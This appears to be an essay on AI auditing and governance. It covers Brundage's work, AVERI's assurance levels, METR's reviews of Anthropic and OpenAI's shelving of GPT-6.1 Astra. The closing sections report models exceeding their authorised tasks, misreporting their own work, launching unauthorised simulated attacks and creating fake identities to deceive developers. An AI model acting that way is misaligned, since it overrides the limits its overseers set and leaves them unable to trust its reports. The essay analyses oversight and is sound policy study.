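A formal proof shows with mathematical certainty that a statement is true, given its assumptions. Formal proof works for some ordinary software, but Brundage and colleagues found it far too immature for large neural networks, partly because nobody could specify mathematically how such a network should behave. They asked only for enough evidence to show that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true.

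Their ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- Institutions: research on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, red teaming, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents.
- Software: records that let investigators trace how a system was built and used, research on how models work internally, and techniques that protect private data.
- Hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public money for academics' computing so that they can test companies' claims.

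### Third-party auditing

A third-party audit is an assessment by an independent outside body with access to non-public information. Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, including personal data, trade secrets and details that would help criminals, but they can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can address this conflict by examining the evidence in confidence and publishing a conclusion.

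An auditor could also help rivals reassure one another without exchanging their plans. Exchanging plans can break competition law, and Brundage and colleagues note that American courts have consistently refused to accept safety as a defence for agreements that restrict competition.

In the 2020 report they described four possible forms of auditing:

1. An independent body audits developers, with government power to police and punish them.
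2. Several government agencies carry out the whole process.
3. One or more private expert organisations do the work.
4. A developer audits itself and publishes some of the results.

Strictly speaking, a self-audit is not a third-party audit. It also does not solve the main problem, because the developer chooses what to examine and what to publish.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* left open whether the companies being audited, large firms in the industry, taxpayers or someone else should pay for the audits. One option was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and private organisations compete to provide the oversight that achieves them. Brundage and his colleagues argued that private auditing should complement government regulation rather than replace it. An auditor can discover that a company broke a promise, but can't pass a law or impose a fine.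 The paper recommended only that a task force study the options.

### The lesson from arms control

In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues consider a setting where no one has authority over the parties. If a state breaks a treaty, other states have to respond themselves, for example with sanctions or by building the same weapon. Inspections let each side see whether the other is complying, but they don't enforce compliance.

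"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" concludes that arms control tends to work better when there is a clear line between permitted and banned weapons, when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, when states can check compliance, and when few states need to agree. AI meets several of these conditions poorly because its military and civilian uses overlap, it is widely available, and compliance is hard to check. In the paper's view, a broad ban on military AI is therefore unlikely to succeed, though bans on particular uses might.

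Hardware is the most promising means of verifying AI developers' claims. Chips are physical objects made in factories, so inspectors can count and track them, whereas anyone can easily copy code or a trained model. Brundage and colleagues stressed that the idea was exploratory and faced major practical obstacles.

### AVERI and its four levels

Brundage returned to auditing after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that aims to make audits of frontier AI effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage linked the institute to the 2020 report and to the need for rivals to trust that they are all following common standards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal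 of $13 million, to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become an auditing firm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which AVERI published at its launch, argues that auditors should assess a whole company, because a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it, and a well-tested model can still be easy to steal. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

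| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, safety records and interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
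| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January, they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They thought that, with significant investment soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

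This leaves a gap in the argument about cooperation. A developer that fears its rivals are secretly neglecting safety needs an audit that can detect deception, but at the recommended levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors largely assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. These audits can reassure a developer about a careless rival much better than about a dishonest one. For rivals as suspicious of each other as the United States and China, Brundage and his co-authors think AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade", may be necessary.

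### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, is the closest thing to a test of these ideas. Three of its staff co-wrote the auditing paper, so the two projects aren't fully separate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, so competitors will evidently accept the same outside reviewer, at least for a voluntary trial.

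METR has examined Anthropic most closely, through a series of reviews of the company's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from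 outside. Confidential evidence therefore changed the reviewers' opinion, which supports the central argument for auditing.

The review was still much less than a full audit. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They ran none of the tests that AAL-1 involves. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither.

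On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had changed the terms and begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and workspace. It kept no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, as the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported.

METR published two results of this deeper access on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds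 up AI research.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR may have changed the company's mind, but doesn't show that it did.

The public could check little of the November assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered. Any auditor of a frontier developer will face this difficulty, because the company most wants to hide its methods from the same rivals who need reassurance. Those rivals have to trust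 the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal.

### Can auditors be independent, numerous and powerful enough?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access. He called this the key step in making any commitment to pace AI development verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

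Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access to models and free use of them. None of this shows that METR softened a conclusion, and its criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against that. The comparison with banking is still weak, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

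Brundage had addressed these problems in general terms in January. To keep auditors independent, he and his colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and that a new body inspect the auditors, modeled on the board that the US Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. They also want the money for audits to come from somewhere other than the audited company, perhaps insurers or an industry levy, but they don't yet recommend a particular method. These proposals are sensible for a future system, but they do little to help anyone decide how far to trust a review today.

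AVERI has its own conflicts of interest. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain from wider auditing, and some of the insurer's staff co-authored the paper. Several AI companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage disclosed both facts and said that no donor provides more than half of AVERI's money.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities. This may produce enough auditors for the lower levels, but the higher levels require people who understand the newest systems in depth, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

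Brundage expects much of the pressure on AI companies to change their conduct to come from business customers, insurers and investors who refuse to deal with unaudited companies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium would be a penalty for rushing. But customers who need the best model have few suppliers to choose from, and some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies.

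Legislation can put firmer pressure on developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require by law annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

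A legal duty addresses part of Gyges's objection, since a company can't cancel it after an unwelcome finding. It also applies to competitors, so a careful company is less likely to be put at a disadvantage by paying for an audit that others skip. The yearly schedule is a weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews. They also warn that if demand grows faster than the supply of good auditors, firms may produce poor audits.

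Neither the Illinois law nor AVERI's framework covers every developer in the AI race. The framework is designed for companies that keep their models on their own servers, and only part of it applies to models that anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that an outside body had tested before its release.

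## AGI readiness and policy research inside a company

Outside auditors depend on people inside an AI company to record what its models can do and to argue for letting outsiders test them. Brundage did this kind of work at OpenAI, where he led the Policy Research team and then the AGI Readiness team.

### What the two teams did

Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, which are published accounts of a model's risks and the tests its developer ran. The teams also wrote about the social effects of language models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), regulation and computing hardware. A sub-team under Pamela Mishkin studied economics. Rosie Campbell, who worked closely with Brundage, tested models for dangerous capabilities and studied whether digital systems could be sentient.

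This is a manager's account of his own teams, and it doesn't separate his work from that of the dozens of people he managed. The practices did last. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and revised it six days later, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Because the developer still chooses the tests, a system card gives outsiders something to check but doesn't replace an audit.

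Brundage contributed to two of the best-known policy papers from this period, but their author lists show that he led neither and that many of his co-authors worked outside OpenAI.

### Frontier AI Regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is about how governments should oversee highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It has six lead authors, two of them from OpenAI, and 18 others listed alphabetically, including Brundage. The paper includes a warning that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

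The definition covers models that could be dangerous as well as those that are, because many of the proposed rules have to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. As a first approximation, regulators could look at models trained with a very large amount of computation, perhaps 10^26 operations.

The paper's case for special rules rests on three problems. The first is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Some abilities improve suddenly as developers scale up a model, and users can add others after release by giving the model tools or training it further. Nobody can test a model on every task in advance.

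Safeguards are also unreliable, because users keep finding instructions that get round them.

The third problem is that models spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted the model on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

These problems are worse together. A company that discovers a dangerous ability late can withdraw the model only if nobody else has a copy, and someone can steal a model even before release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin during development, whereas many existing proposals dealt only with particular uses, such as law enforcement.

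"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that governments help set safety standards, require developers to disclose information, and make sure they comply. The initial standards would include assessing risks before release, letting outside experts examine the model, basing the release decision on the results, and reassessing the model when new information appears.

Licensing is the most forceful option. A licence to deploy a model would resemble approval for a new drug, while a licence to develop one has fewer precedents. The United States does already require special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that regulation could strengthen established companies, burden safety research and fall under the industry's influence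 if regulators lacked expertise. This warning matters especially in a paper with authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that might stop a new competitor.

Governments have since adopted parts of this programme. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Neither the act nor the code requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

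### Governing computing power

Brundage had a larger role in the second paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists its 19 authors in approximate order of contribution, with Brundage fifth and one of eight primary authors.

Like the 2020 report, they consider hardware easier to control than code or trained models. They argue that computing hardware, or "compute", is:

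- Detectable: training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- Excludable: a supplier or government can keep chips from someone.
- Quantifiable: people can measure, report and verify how much computing power a developer has.
- Made by few suppliers: a handful of companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

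This could help a regulator. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 of these chips busy for about 96 days. A project of that size is hard to hide, and an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can calculate the most computation the developer could have used.

Sastry and colleagues described three uses for this kind of control. Governments could learn more about AI development, for example by making cloud companies report large training runs. They could direct computing power towards beneficial projects. They could also enforce rules, perhaps with chips that require several parties to consent to a risky training run. The authors disagreed about which measures were desirable and did not recommend specific policies.

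Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the run in the example would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, and a rule that applied from 10^26 operations would not cover it. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. Controls on compute may also expose private or commercial information, push other countries to build their own supply chains, and give whoever runs them a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy and reviewing the controls regularly.

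In October 2024 Brundage pointed out that people in AI companies had realised they could improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, as well as when they train it. He added that public analysis of what this meant for policy had barely begun. For example, a limit on training computation alone would miss part of what makes a system capable.

### What "ready" means

Brundage uses "ready for AGI" as shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems".

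Brundage says "increasingly capable" because he considers AGI an overloaded term that makes it sound as though AI either is or isn't general. A system might outperform most programmers and still be unreliable at running a project. While he was at OpenAI, his team was working on a scale of levels instead.

OpenAI's later use of the term supports his objection. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers while preparing to offer the model to paying customers. The company had judged that Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and it chose safeguards based on that specific judgement rather than on the announcement of an AGI era.

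Brundage distinguishes OpenAI's readiness to handle powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes the ability to regulate OpenAI. A company could have excellent internal controls while governments had no way to deal with a careless competitor. In October 2024 he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

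Brundage left open whether those unprepared for AGI today were on track to be ready in time, since that depended on safety culture, regulation, the pace of progress and how hard safety turned out to be. But he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

The distinction is useful, but Brundage's verdict that no lab is ready is hard to test. He did not say what level of capability the labs were unready for, or what evidence would show that a lab had become ready. To meet the standard of his own 2020 work on verifiable claims, he would need to state more precisely what a ready lab would do.

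### The case for leaving

In October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI because he thought he could do more for AI policy from outside the industry.

Brundage wanted to publish more freely. He found it hard to write about everything he considered important because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people examined its publications from different angles. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

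He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He assumed that working with colleagues every day had affected his judgement, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Warnings that AI was advancing quickly could sound like hype when they came from a company selling AI.

Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI lacked, and he expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside the company.

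Brundage took the reasons for staying at OpenAI seriously. If he left, he would lose some information about the newest systems and the chance to influence what OpenAI did with them. He thought each product release could shape norms and regulation, and that culture mattered especially at AI companies because the law left so many decisions to their staff. He advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, and thought safety and security work was more likely than policy research to benefit from being done inside the company.

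His argument is therefore mainly about which research to do inside a company and which to do outside. It is strong for research on regulation, where an author's employer is an obvious conflict of interest, but weaker for judging how dangerous a company's systems are. Brundage played down the loss of inside information because he saw no large gap in 2024 between what the labs had and what the public could use. By 2026 developers were holding back some of their strongest models, and METR's reviewers changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing confidential examples. To judge such systems, an outsider now needs either an agreement with the company or a legal right of access.

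OpenAI offered to support Brundage's new work with money, free use of its models and early access, without reviewing what he published. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because the support could compromise his independence or appear to.

### Other readings of the departure

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

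*End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, treats Brundage's exit as a sign that "OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead". It connects the timing of his exit to reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company, and suggests that he may have kept his criticism mild to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from working there. That is possible but difficult to test, because a harsh farewell would also have counted as evidence of decline.

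Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, offers a more ordinary explanation for why Brundage left. His job had narrowed as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally led him to leave. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's request for comment, and his essay doesn't give this reason. An OpenAI spokesperson said independent research would let him have a wider impact.

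There is better evidence that the company was changing. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said that the number of staff working on AGI safety had dropped from about 30 to 16 in 2024. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what people could publish. His account fits Brundage's complaint about publishing, though Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left, and he could not speak for everyone who resigned.

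Campbell left soon afterwards for reasons closer to the pessimistic reading. She told colleagues that, after Brundage's exit and the end of the team, she no longer saw a place for her kind of work inside OpenAI. Changes over the previous year and the loss of people who had shaped its culture had unsettled her. She also urged those who stayed to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

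Brundage chose to do policy research elsewhere, while Campbell felt that the company no longer had room for hers. He weighed what he personally could achieve inside and outside the company, but his argument largely leaves out how his departure would affect his colleagues. Campbell's account suggests that when the team broke up, at least one colleague lost the setting that made her work possible.

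### Urgency and international rivalry

Leaving OpenAI also gave Brundage more freedom to argue that governments should act quickly. A few years earlier, he had told members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, that forecasting AI might not be the best use of their time, because many policies would make sense whether a given capability arrived in five years or fifteen.

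Brundage still thought many policies did not depend much on the exact timeline, but he had come to believe that most policymakers would not adopt them unless the situation seemed urgent. He cited the many warnings before COVID about the need to prepare for pandemics. Forecasts could help by giving officials a credible reason to act now, especially if researchers measured current systems, projected the trends and showed what difference particular policies would make.

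Forecasters face an awkward incentive because an alarming forecast may win more attention than an accurate one. Brundage wanted claims of urgency to be truthful as well as persuasive, and he recognised that even rigorous forecasts might not produce action. He himself predicted that dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most.

He did not think urgency justified a race against rival countries. He thought treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies made developers more likely to cut corners and increased the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China. But he thought autocratic countries had enough hardware and were improving their algorithms enough to build very sophisticated systems, so a Western lead would not remove the need to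 cooperate.

Supporters of a race can reply that a country that slows down can't be sure its rival will too. Brundage's answer relies on finding ways to verify what each side is doing, and he called the existing proposals for international policy either bad or vague. His interest in compute complicates this, because he wanted the US agency that oversees chip exports to have more money and staff, and China can see export controls as an attempt to hold it back. He also suggested giving several countries a veto over very large uses of compute, which would restrain the leader as well as its rivals, but he conceded that this might be hard to do.

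OpenAI has since moved some way towards his position. In a 2026 policy statement, it promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, but it has not yet persuaded governments to agree on one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra as a test of readiness

OpenAI's September 2026 decision to cancel the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is one way to check whether Brundage's verdict still applied two years later. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the decision and given safety as the reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other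 whether it accurately reported what it had done.

This is evidence of progress. OpenAI had tests that its own model could fail, and it acted on the results even though the delay hurt its business. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had also begun to control models before release, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Brundage had told colleagues in his farewell message that internal use would become increasingly important.

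The case doesn't show that OpenAI was ready, because it found the problem only after training a model that was more deceptive than the last one and scheduling it for release. A model can also do worse than its predecessor without being unsafe in absolute terms, and this predecessor had serious faults of its own. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

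Jackson's main objection concerns the world's readiness. OpenAI made the decision itself, and Jackson argued that a private company with strong financial reasons to release its best model should not have that responsibility. A competitor might choose differently. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, leaving the public to trust that it would fix the faults. Jackson called for regulation under which governments would assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, much like the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed in 2023.
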